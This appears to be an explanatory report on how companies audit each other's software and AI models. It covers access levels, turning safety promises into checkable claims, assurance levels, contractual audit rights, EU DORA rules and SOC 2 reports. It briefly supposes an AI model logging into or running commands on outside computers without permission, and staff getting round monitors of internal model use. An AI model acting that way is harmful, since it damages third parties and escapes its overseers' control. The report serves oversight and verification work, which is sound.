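# Code audits between commercial partners: access, trust and the limits of verifying safety practices

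## What companies inspect in each other's software and why

A code audit is an inspection of a company's software, and often of its AI models, that another company carries out or commissions to test stated claims. Companies that build on each other's products have reason to want one. A cloud provider depends on the security of chips it did not design, and a laboratory that publishes an AI model depends on other firms to run it properly. Many of the claims they want to check concern safety practices, which are the steps a company takes to prevent harm from its systems, such as testing them, monitoring them in use, restricting access and responding when something goes wrong.

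A hospital might rent a booking assistant that uses a language model to answer patients' typed questions. A separate filter blocks any reply that mentions a drug dose and passes the patient to a nurse. The supplier promises that this filter is always on. The hospital conducts a code audit if it sends people to check that promise by testing the assistant, reading its code or going through the supplier's records.

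The word "audit" also covers other kinds of inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. The audits they propose include both. The hospital is mainly verifying. A security test, or penetration test, is closer to evaluation because the testers improvise attacks, combine small weaknesses and report whatever they find, including faults that no promise covered.

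Certification differs in who inspects and for whom. In its draft guidelines on auditing, the international standards body ISO (2025) describes internal audits as first-party and audits of outside suppliers as second-party, and distinguishes both from third-party certification. The hospital's audit is second-party even if the hospital hires specialists to do it. The hospital can also choose its own criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow an audit against a published standard, the law, or requirements specified by an interested party, such as those in a customer's contract.

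A regulator can demand access to a company's software without its consent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, and the AI Act lets it fine providers. A commercial partner can only use the rights in its contract or take its business elsewhere.

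### From escrow to AI laboratories

The oldest arrangement, escrow, involved little reading of the code. A customer that runs its business on licensed software is in trouble if the supplier goes bankrupt, but the supplier regards the source code, the text of the program as engineers write it, as one of its most valuable secrets. Under escrow, the supplier deposits the code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer only if the supplier fails or stops maintaining the product. One such agent set up in San Francisco in 1982. Escrow protects against abandonment but does little to help the customer judge whether the code is any good. National governments wanted to know this, and Microsoft began to let them examine the source code of Windows in 2003. In 2010 the Chinese telecom supplier Huawei opened a centre in England to examine the equipment it sold to British networks.

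AI laboratories, by contrast, started with testing from the outside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that the voluntary external audits known at the time had mostly consisted of sending inputs to a model and studying the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user at the end of that year, though a few had seen internal documents. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for an extended period with access to its internal systems, could examine much more.

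### Who inspects whom

The best-documented inspections are by customers. Google sells cloud computing on machines with Intel processors, some of which have a feature called TDX that is meant to keep a customer's rented machine private even from the cloud company that runs it. Google therefore depends on TDX to keep its promise to its own customers. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities after reviewing Intel's code before release. In 2025, Google reviewed a newer version, which had grown by 34,862 lines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes five more vulnerabilities, one of which let the host's software fully compromise a protected machine. Microsoft, another cloud provider, spent four months reviewing the same version with Intel's engineers, according to Intel's summary.

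Intel also benefited, because its customers found bugs before attackers did and it could advertise the fact. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* does so, and reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions in addition to the five vulnerabilities. Suppliers usually fear that their methods will leak, that a list of flaws in their products will reach someone who wants to exploit them, and that the customer will use the findings to push down the price.

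There is less evidence about what investors inspect. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety work, lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. The team tested the model for harmful content and psychological harms, among other things. This is an example of an investor's staff testing a product, not inspecting how a laboratory is run. An investor would presumably want to know whether an accident or a lawsuit could wipe out its stake, but a laboratory raising money has good reason not to volunteer the answer.

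The owner of a model may need to inspect the firms that host it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that anyone can run them. Users then complained of odd benchmark scores. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traces many of the complaints to wrong settings for how the model picks its words, and reports widespread differences between its own service and other firms' versions of the same model. It responded with six checks, released five of them for anyone to run against a host, and promised a public leaderboard. The worry is that users who get bad answers from a careless host will blame the model. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors against its own service, and the hosts have reason to want the tests made public.

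A landlord can also inspect its tenant. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Elon Musk wrote that he agreed to lease a data centre to Anthropic after spending time with its senior staff to learn how they keep their model "good for humanity". Such meetings may well be useful, but they count as an audit only if someone checks the answers.

A buyer inspects a takeover target's software because it will inherit any problems. Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and discovered two years later that intruders had been inside Starwood's guest reservation system since 2014. Inspection is risky for the target because the deal may collapse, leaving the would-be buyer, perhaps a competitor, with a good knowledge of its code.

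Companies are least willing to be inspected by their opponents in a lawsuit. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. The inspector in a lawsuit is looking for evidence to use against the owner, so any search could prove expensive for the owner. Rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from each other's tests how their own safeguards compare, but the tests may also help a competitor catch up.

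Inspectors also have information to protect. If the hospital sends the supplier its list of trick questions, the supplier can adjust the assistant to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues warn about this in AI audits generally. This risk explains why Google DeepMind and xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute, say they neither log nor keep what outside testers type into their models, though Google DeepMind makes an exception when the testers agree to share it.

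### What there is to inspect

Even the hospital's modest assistant offers an inspector seven different kinds of evidence.

| What the hospital could inspect | What that is in the booking assistant | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that sends each reply through the filter | Whether some replies can skip the filter |
| Configuration | The list of blocked terms and the switch that turns the filter off | Whether the filter is on for this hospital |
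| Weights | The learned numbers inside the language model | What the model would write with no filter |
| Training data | The texts and past chats that shaped the model | Whether private patient records went in |
| Logs | The record of questions, replies and blocked messages | How often a dose has reached a patient |
| Internal records | Release checklists, approvals, incident reports | Who may change the filter, and what followed the last failure |
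| Staff | The engineers and managers responsible | Whether anyone follows the written procedure |

Configuration deserves attention because a filter can be off even when the code is flawless. Someone may have turned it off for one customer during a demonstration and forgotten to turn it back on. For an AI system, the configuration also includes the company's standing instructions to the model and the tools the model can use. Brundage and colleagues point out that a small change to any of these can alter the risk even though the model stays the same.

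Audits of companies that train large models also cover computing hardware. A laboratory that cannot account for its chips may have lost track of what it is running, or may be hiding a model from the auditors.

Software owners rarely give reviewers access to all their code. Google's reviewers had Intel's main TDX code, but not the source of a component called MCHECK, which checks that the machine is correctly set up before TDX starts. Swidowski and colleagues describe it as "undocumented, closed source, and complex". Their findings are still valid, but they don't show that the parts the reviewers never saw are free of flaws.

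### Black box, white box and the grades between

Engineers classify access to a system by how much of its internals the inspector can see. Their terms for this come from security and software testing, and Casper and colleagues adapt them to AI.

Black-box access lets a customer only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. A hospital with this access can type "how much ibuprofen can I give a toddler?" and read the reply. If the assistant declines, the hospital cannot tell whether a filter blocked a dangerous answer or the model never wrote one.

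This category includes several useful levels of access. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 access ranging from the normal service with its filters on, to the same service with filters off, to a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers could still only send and read text at every level. But with the filter off, the hospital would at least learn how much difference the filter makes.

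Grey-box access adds some internal information. The supplier might show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, so the hospital could see when the model politely refused to give a dose but was almost as likely to give one.

White-box access is permission to examine or modify a model's weights and internal computations. An inspector can trace what happens inside the model as it forms a reply, or retrain it slightly to see whether it has hidden dangerous knowledge. The owner's main fear is that someone will copy the weights, since anyone who has them has the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any analysis on the model but cannot take the weights away.

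None of this necessarily includes the source code. Casper and colleagues class code separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Another paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), counts source code as part of white-box access. Two companies could sign an agreement for "white-box access" and understand it differently, so listing the items it covers is safer.

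The two papers also differ in emphasis on how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves, and warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help attackers. Earlier the same year, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit because there are far too many possible inputs to try, and rare failures are missed. Their argument about the number of inputs is sound, even though some of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models as its business and would benefit from deeper access.

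The hospital's case suggests that ranking the levels of access from weak to strong can be misleading. The model's weights are nearly useless for finding out whether the filter is always on. A month of logs and information about who can turn the filter off would be far more useful, and the supplier would probably lose less by sharing them.

### A safe product and a sound practice

Suppose the hospital does all this and the assistant passes. On the day of the audit, no dose gets through, the code has no gaps and the switch is on. Two weeks later, patients complain that the assistant keeps blocking harmless questions, and an engineer loosens the filter without asking anyone. The audit's finding was correct, but it was about the product as it was that day, so the hospital can no longer rely on it.

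Product safety describes a system at a particular time, while safety practices are what an organisation does over months, including who must approve a change, which tests run before a release and how people respond to an incident. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from one part. A company may show its safest product while running a riskier one elsewhere, perhaps an internal tool with wider permissions. Safe components may combine into an unsafe system. The public service may be well guarded while the model weights sit on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues propose examining the company as a whole, using decision records, escalation logs and staff interviews. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in large audits, but the problem they describe can arise in any software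 firm.

A company with sound practices can also ship a faulty product. Intel's TDX code had a flaw serious enough to defeat its main purpose, yet Intel had given an outside company the source code and told Google that it had fixed all five vulnerabilities by the time the report came out. That is decent evidence of a working practice, at least for this product and with a customer as important as Google watching. A hospital renting a booking assistant should not count on the same treatment. It would do well to ask its supplier for a record of the assistant's last serious fault, showing when it came to light, who decided what to do, and how long patients went on using the assistant in the meantime.

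## Turning a safety promise into a claim that can be checked

The supplier of the hospital's booking assistant promised that the dose filter is always on. Before anyone can check this, the hospital and the supplier have to agree on what would break the promise. An engineer might switch the filter off for ten minutes at 3 a.m., when no patient is using the assistant. Or the filter might be running but miss a dose written as "two spoonfuls". The supplier will probably argue that neither case breaks the promise, and the hospital may well disagree.

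A safety claim is a statement about a system or practice precise enough for evidence to refute it. To write one, the two sides have to settle which system they mean, over what period, what they will measure, what result counts as a failure, and what evidence would prove the claim false. The hospital's version might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May, the filter checked every reply the assistant sent to this hospital's patients, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 delivered replies mentioned a drug dose.

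The evidence is the assistant's message log. A single delivered reply with no filter decision beside it refutes the first half of the claim.

The threshold in the second half determines how much work the check takes. Suppose nurses read randomly chosen replies and find no doses. Dividing three by the number of replies they read gives, roughly, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. After 300 clean replies, the true rate could still be one in 100. They need about 3,000 clean replies to support "fewer than one in 1,000", and about three million to support "fewer than one in a million". No sample can establish "never", so if the hospital needs that, it has to search the whole log automatically or read the code.

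### The condition on Anthropic's data centre

Elon Musk has attached a vaguer condition to a much bigger contract. His rocket company SpaceX absorbed his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a competitor. When the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies that take the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, and that it could take its computers back from any customer whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reproduces the posts and remarks that Musk presumably decides what counts as harm.

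Those posts contain the only confirmed wording of the condition. The press release did not include the condition, and neither Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether it was in the contract.

The companies' later filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, have not settled the matter. The passage describing the agreements in SpaceX's May prospectus, which Willison (2026) also reproduces, gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, but does not mention harm. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements themselves, and SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts that it did not have to file. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits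 to its own prospectus in October. Rijo (2026) goes through them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* and mentions two office leases but no agreement with SpaceX.

Under the current terms Anthropic described, it may spend up to $120.5 billion, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after lock-in periods ending in January and March 2027. Anthropic kept those terms in its amended prospectus of 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

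SpaceX will therefore soon be able to take its computers back without accusing Anthropic of anything. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) quotes a 28 May post in which Musk said that if computing capacity ran short, "we might need it back at some point". A harm clause, if the contract has one, would matter mainly during the lock-in periods, or if SpaceX wanted Anthropic out in less than 90 days. By mid-November nobody had reported that either side had given notice.

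If the clause were in the contract and SpaceX sent inspectors, they would not know what to check. "Their AI" might mean only the models on SpaceX's machines, or every copy of Claude, including those on computers that Anthropic rents from Amazon. "Actions" may or may not include advice that a person then follows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of economic disruption from AI and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. It is unclear whether a security incident or a lost job counts as harm to humanity, and whether a new drug would make up for the lost job. SpaceX and Anthropic could agree on every fact in the logs and still disagree on these questions, so deeper access would not help. With this wording, Gene Munster, an investor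 whom Roytburg interviewed, is right that the provision itself matters less than who is running it.

A broad condition works as a right to leave, and an audit can add very little to it. It does cover disasters that nobody thought to list, and Musk may want that freedom.

A version that inspectors could check has to pick a particular kind of harm. Breaking into other people's computers is a reasonable choice, given Anthropic's own warning:

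> In all tests and training runs that Anthropic carries out at SpaceX's data centres from 1 January to 30 June 2027, no model logs in to, or runs commands on, a computer outside Anthropic's control without the owner's written permission. If one does, Anthropic tells the owner and the agreed assessor within 72 hours of the first alert.

The assessor would need the record of outgoing connections, the list of computers that each test is allowed to touch, and the incident reports with their times. One successful login to a stranger's computer would show that the first sentence is false, and a warning sent after five days would show that the second is false. The two companies should also agree beforehand that missing logs count as a failure, because otherwise losing them would be the easiest way to pass. SpaceX runs the building, so it could presumably keep its own record of the traffic leaving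 it, which the assessor could compare with Anthropic's. SpaceX should not be the assessor, because it competes with Anthropic. The contract should settle what SpaceX may do if the claim turns out to be false.

This draft would not cover a customer who uses Claude to help design a weapon, or a model that does damage from someone else's data centre. SpaceX would have to write a separate claim for each harm it worries about, and would still miss some.

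### Which evidence suits which claim

The table below lists typical promises a customer might ask an AI company to make, reworded to be more precise. "Model tests" means black-box tests of the running system.

| Claim | Code | Model tests | Logs | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer chats from 2026 went into training | Whether the program that collects training text leaves them out | A leak, if the model repeats a sentence found only in those chats | Which files each training run read | Whether anyone copied data by hand |
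| The company finished its bioweapons test before releasing the model | What the test measures, but not when it ran | Whether a repeat gives a similar score | When the test ended, on which version, and when the release began | Whether anyone read the results before approving the release |
| The company monitors all internal use of its newest model | Which internal tools send records to the monitor | Whether a harmless planted request raises an alarm | Sessions that the monitor missed | Who reads the alarms, and how staff get round them |
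| Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Whether the permission system demands two approvals | Nothing | Copies with one approver, or approvals given within seconds | Emergency accounts and shared passwords |
| The public service refuses at least 99% of an agreed set of weapons questions | Whether every route to the model passes through the safeguards | The refusal rate itself | Whether real users get answers by rewording the questions | Whether staff trained the model on those very questions |
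| The company warns affected customers within 72 hours of a serious incident | Whether alerts reach the people on duty | Nothing | The time between the first alert and the warning | Incidents that nobody wrote down |

Model tests don't help verify two of these claims. For example, a tester can't learn how many people must approve a copy of a model's weights by chatting with the model.

The claim about customer chats is harder to establish than the claim about the bioweapons test, though both sound equally definite. Two reliable records are enough to show that the test finished on Monday, before the release began on Thursday. To show that no chats went into training, the auditors need complete lists of the training runs and the files each run used. A customer can improve its chances of catching a breach by planting a made-up sentence in its own chats, such as "the purple otter pays rent in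 Antwerp", and later asking the model to complete it. If the model completes it correctly, the company needs to explain why, but the customer learns very little from an incorrect completion because models do not memorise all their training data.

Logs are usually the strongest evidence for claims about practice, but the company under audit writes them. An auditor should compare them with records kept by someone else, or at least by a different team for a different reason. Finance departments, for example, tend to keep records of what training runs cost, which an auditor can use to find runs missing from the engineers' logs.

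In an interview, an engineer's assurance that everyone follows the two-person rule proves little. But an engineer might also mention that people share the emergency password on busy weekends. The code and the logs might never reveal this, because the system would record each of the copies made this way as properly approved.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thoroughly the auditors investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels are easiest to follow with one claim in mind, such as the promise to monitor all internal use of the newest model.

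An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, see its written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to words, and can turn off some of its filters. They get much less information about the company itself: an organisation chart, a list of key staff, a limited set of internal documents, some interviews and the company's written statements. They could read the monitoring policy and ask the head of security about it, but they would largely have to trust that the company follows it. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

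An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditors get samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, information about past incidents, and its full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also ask staff in several departments how decisions get made in practice and compare the answers with the written policy. To check the monitoring claim, they could pick a week and compare the model's usage with the monitor's records. Brundage and colleagues set this level as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected it to become feasible by the middle of the year if someone invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising the methods.

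Audits at both levels can catch honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud. A company that wanted to hide an unmonitored project from AAL-2 auditors could try to keep it out of the samples.

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, brings in subcontractors, has white-box access to all the models and can examine any area of concern, including an odd project someone mentions over lunch. AAL-4 adds continuous checks designed to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditors, and aims to provide enough confidence for an international treaty. Only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out serious deception, so anyone relying on an AAL-3 report still needs some trust that the company has not deceived the auditors in an elaborate way. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither level is feasible yet.

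The scheme is more informative than the phrase "independently audited", which could describe two weeks of typing questions into a chatbot. Its weakness for a commercial customer is that one number combines the length of the audit, the depth of access and the methods. The hospital could check its filter claim quite well with three months of complete message logs, without seeing the model's internals or interviewing managers, but that audit would score very low on the scale. A long white-box study of a model, meanwhile, may not establish who can copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of whole companies, where a broad rating makes more sense. A customer with a few specific worries would learn more by asking how confident the auditors are in each claim.

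### How a clean report can mislead

The draft claim for SpaceX covers only tests and training runs at SpaceX's data centres, but Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Infobae. If a tenant in that position ran its riskiest tests on Amazon's machines, the assessor could monitor SpaceX's data centres for six months and truthfully report no incidents. Readers could not use that report to judge the tenant's safety practices as a whole, because it would leave out those tests.

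Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is easiest to read, often without meaning to. A test server is easier to inspect than the live service. The standard product is better documented than a version built for one large customer, which may have different safeguards. Some services send questions to different models depending on the user or the time of day, so an auditor who tests only on weekday mornings may never test a weaker model used at other times.

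Suppose the hospital's supplier sends a report with this finding: "In March, we found no drug doses in 5,000 replies from version 4.2, tested in English on the supplier's test server." The auditors may have made no mistakes, but they didn't test the system as the hospital uses it. Some of the hospital's patients write in Spanish, the supplier moved to version 4.3 in April, and somebody left the switch off on the live server.

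The easiest way to spot the problem is to compare the wording of the original promise with that of the finding. Here the promise refers to "the assistant", "patients" and "always", but the finding covers only version 4.2's answers to English test questions in March. There may be a good reason for each change, but the supplier should be able to give it.

Knowing who chose what to examine also helps. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something worrying. A report is more convincing if it lists what the auditors asked for and did not get. If every system examined passed, the report should include the total number of systems the company has.

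Readers can also look for what the company fixed during the audit. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe let a company repair faults before the results come out. This is good for safety, but a reader who sees only the final result cannot tell a company that had no faults from one that had twelve and fixed them the week before publication. The second company may have good engineers, but a customer would want to know how the faults arose.

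Finally, the finding should come with conditions under which it lapses. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion expire automatically once one of its main assumptions stops being true. The finding on the booking assistant would then expire if the supplier released a new version, changed the filter or added a language. Outsiders often get only a summary or a report from which the company has removed confidential passages. If the hospital does, it should ask for the full description of the scope, including versions, dates and exclusions, which the supplier can usually provide without revealing how its software works.

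## Writing the right to inspect into the contract

The hospital's claim about its dose filter depends on three months of message logs, and the supplier has no duty to hand them over unless the contract creates one. The term that does this is an audit right, which lets one party inspect the other's systems or records. A customer has the best chance of getting one before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. The hospital's lawyer might open with this:

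> 1. The hospital may inspect all systems, code and records connected with the assistant.
> 2. It may do so without notice, as often as it likes, at the supplier's expense.
> 3. It may share its findings with anyone it believes to be at risk.
> 4. The supplier will repair every fault within 15 days, and the hospital may return to check.
> 5. If the supplier refuses or fails an inspection, the hospital may stop paying and end the contract.

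The supplier's lawyer will object to every line, in most cases with good reason.

### Bargaining over the terms

A right to inspect "all systems, code and records" would expose other customers' data and the program the supplier's business depends on. The supplier will offer something narrower, perhaps "records concerning the hospital's data". That wording leaves out the code that sends each reply through the filter, and probably the switch that turns the filter off.

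Even a powerful customer may accept a fairly narrow right to inspect. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which bind firms that sell it goods, services or software, let OpenAI or its chosen auditor review a supplier's "relevant books, records, and facilities" as far as is reasonably necessary to check compliance. The list does not mention source code. A separate term entitles OpenAI to the results of the supplier's code reviews and security tests, but OpenAI would have to argue for access to the code itself.

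The measures also mainly cover the security of OpenAI's data and the continuity of the service. A hospital that copied them could check how well the supplier guards patient records, but would struggle to check the dose filter. It would do better to name what its claim depends on: the message log, the history of changes to the filter's settings, and the code that connects the filter to the assistant.

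The hospital wants to arrive unannounced because the supplier could turn a filter back on in seconds. The supplier wants a few weeks' notice so it can free up engineers and keep other customers' information out of view. OpenAI's terms require "reasonable notice". Its *Professional services security measures* (2026), which covers subcontractors that provide services to OpenAI or on its behalf, limits reviews to normal business hours. Long notice makes a check of current settings unreliable, but it affects a check of last month's logs much less, especially if the hospital already has a copy. OpenAI's suppliers have to provide audit logs on request, with no notice period. The hospital could ask for the same access to logs and accept a month's notice for visits.

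How often a hospital should inspect depends mostly on the supplier's time. If 40 hospitals each came every quarter, the supplier would host 160 visits a year. One visit a year, plus another after a serious incident or a major change to the assistant, is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's clause sets no limit on the number of reviews and continues for a year after the contract ends. But suppliers only have to keep their code-review and test results for 12 months, so an inspector who arrives in the last week of that extra year may find almost no records from the contract period. A hospital that wants to look back should require the supplier to keep the records for at least as long as the audit right lasts.

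The supplier would like the hospital to pay for everything, including the hours its engineers spend answering questions, partly because charging discourages unnecessary inspections. Licensing contracts often have the inspecting party pay unless it finds a serious breach, in which case the other side pays. The two sides then need to define "serious" to avoid disputes over what qualifies. They should also fix a daily rate for the engineers' time, since a supplier that can set the rate after the hospital requests an inspection can make the right too expensive to use.

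The supplier wants the hospital to keep everything its inspectors see confidential. The hospital can accept most of that, but suppose its inspectors discover that the filter misses doses written in Spanish, and 39 other hospitals use the same filter. Under a strict confidentiality clause, the hospital would have to keep quiet for however long the supplier took to act. It needs an exception that lets it tell regulators, and another that lets it warn the other hospitals if the supplier has not done so within, say, two weeks. An outside evaluator that intends to publish would need wider exceptions.

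Under OpenAI's 2026 terms, a subcontractor may not tell a customer or a regulator about a security incident involving their systems or data unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. OpenAI has a sensible reason for this restriction, since several companies announcing half-understood facts at once would cause confusion. The restriction also lets OpenAI decide when its own customers learn about an incident.

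OpenAI's two documents set different repair deadlines. Under the 2025 measures, a supplier of online services has 60 days to fix a critical or high-severity flaw affecting OpenAI's data, or must promptly explain what other protections it has in place and what risk remains. The 2026 terms for subcontractors allow 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high ones and 90 for moderate ones, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Subcontractors must also promptly report any gap in their compliance, and OpenAI must approve the plan for closing it.

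Suppliers dislike losing control of their engineers' priorities, and a rushed repair can break something else. Suppliers can also respond to tight deadlines by downgrading the flaw. Under the 2026 schedule, calling a critical flaw moderate gives them 75 more days to repair it. The hospital could avoid a dispute over severity by agreeing with the supplier in advance that any delivered reply containing a dose counts as critical.

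The hospital will want to check the repair for itself by repeating the failed test and adding new questions that the supplier could not prepare for. The supplier will fear that the return visit will become a second full audit. Limiting the visit to the listed faults and anything the repair changed should satisfy both.

The hardest term to get right is what happens when the supplier refuses an inspection, because the hospital's strongest remedy, cancelling the contract, also harms the hospital. SpaceX could presumably find another tenant for a data centre, but if a hospital cancels its booking assistant on Friday, patients cannot book on Monday. Both sides know the hospital will not carry out that threat, so smaller remedies are more believable. The contract could treat a refused inspection as a failed one, let the hospital withhold a fifth of the fee, and require the supplier to switch off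 free-text answers while keeping the booking calendar running. If the hospital does leave, the supplier should have to keep the service running for a few months while the hospital moves to a replacement.

### The rights EU law gives banks

Few small customers could win all these terms from a large technology company, but in finance the European Union has made some of them compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurance companies and investment firms, among others (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). It applies from 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

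Article 30 sets out what a bank's technology contracts must contain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier has to grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, to anyone the bank appoints and to the bank's regulator. According to Advisera's *Article 30*, inspectors may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and no other contractual arrangement may impede these rights. A supplier therefore cannot use another document, such as a policy barring all visitors from its data centres, to withdraw the access it has granted.

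The word "unrestricted" has caused some alarm. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, called the wording "very troublesome" and argued that it conflicted with other rules. One reason for concern is that a cloud company keeps many customers' data on the same machines, and a bank would not want another bank's inspectors to have access to them. Article 30 lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers' rights, but the supplier must still cooperate fully with inspections.

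A right to inspect can also fail for practical reasons. Copla's *DORA Contractual Arrangements Explained* advises banks to settle how often they will audit, which areas they will cover and what standards they will use, and warns that a right nobody can exercise does not satisfy the law. Copla sells compliance services, so it gains from a strict reading, but this reading fits the wording of Article 30. DORA also requires contracts to include a right to terminate, so a supplier cannot bargain it away. The law's preamble, reproduced in ISO Docs' *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, calls for transition periods during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.30* lists a requirement that suppliers help with incidents either for free or at a price fixed in advance.

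A bank could use these rights to inspect an AI system, but they are strongest for services the bank cannot operate without. A model that decides which payments to block would probably count as one, but a chatbot that books branch appointments probably would not, even if it sometimes gave customers very bad advice.

### One audit for many customers

DORA also allows pooled audits, in which several customers inspect one supplier together. EIOPA explains that a financial firm can audit a supplier itself, appoint someone else to do it or, where appropriate, join a pooled audit, especially if several firms depend on the same supplier.

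The savings can be large. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals sends two inspectors for a week, at £5,000 per inspector per week. Each hospital pays £10,000, and the supplier spends 40 weeks of the year receiving visitors. If the hospitals instead jointly hire five inspectors for three weeks, the total comes to £75,000, or £1,875 each. The supplier spends 37 fewer weeks receiving visitors, and the inspectors have three weeks to understand the system. The supplier would also find it much harder to refuse 40 customers acting together.

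Members of a pool have to agree on what to inspect, and they will tend to choose what they have in common. They might examine the standard filter thoroughly and never look at the switch that someone turned off for one hospital. If the team makes a mistake, all 40 hospitals rely on the wrong result. Each hospital should therefore keep the right to send its own inspectors as well, even if it rarely uses it.

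One question to EIOPA concerned a supplier owned entirely by its customers, whose representatives at the general meeting would approve the choice of auditor. The customers want to hear about every fault, but they might prefer a clean report because they also own the supplier. EIOPA stressed in its answer how much flexibility the law gives financial firms, which is fair, but customers in such an arrangement would be wise to have someone other than the supplier's management draw up the shortlist of auditors.

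According to the Dutch financial regulator AFM, the smallest financial firms may agree to rely on an independent inspector chosen by the supplier instead of inspecting the supplier themselves, as long as they can always ask that inspector for the information they need.

### What a SOC 2 report tests and omits

Most customers never send their own inspectors and instead ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. These are the routines that keep its systems in order, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The firm works from criteria published by the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

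A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. OpenAI requires its suppliers to have an independent audit every year and gives a Type 2 report and the security standard ISO 27001 as examples of what it will accept.

To test the rule about departing employees, the accountant might take the list of everyone who left during the period, choose 25 names and check when each account was closed. This provides evidence about a practice that a customer would have trouble collecting alone. But the sample is small, and by the same arithmetic as for the nurses' reading of replies, 25 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 12%.

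The bigger problem for the hospital is that the supplier's managers write the description of the system and its controls. If they do not list a control that keeps the dose filter on, the accountant has no reason to test one. Accountants rarely read source code. They check that someone approved each change, so a change that breaks the filter passes if it has the right signatures. They also do not normally test what a language model tells patients. If the supplier rents its model from an AI laboratory, it can leave the laboratory's controls out of the report, an approach accountants call the carve-out method. The hospital would then need a second report from the laboratory.

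Suppliers like SOC 2 because one report can satisfy hundreds of customers without on-site inspections by any of them. Suppliers also choose and pay the accountant, who presumably wants to be rehired the next year. A customer has little influence over these arrangements unless its contract grants it.

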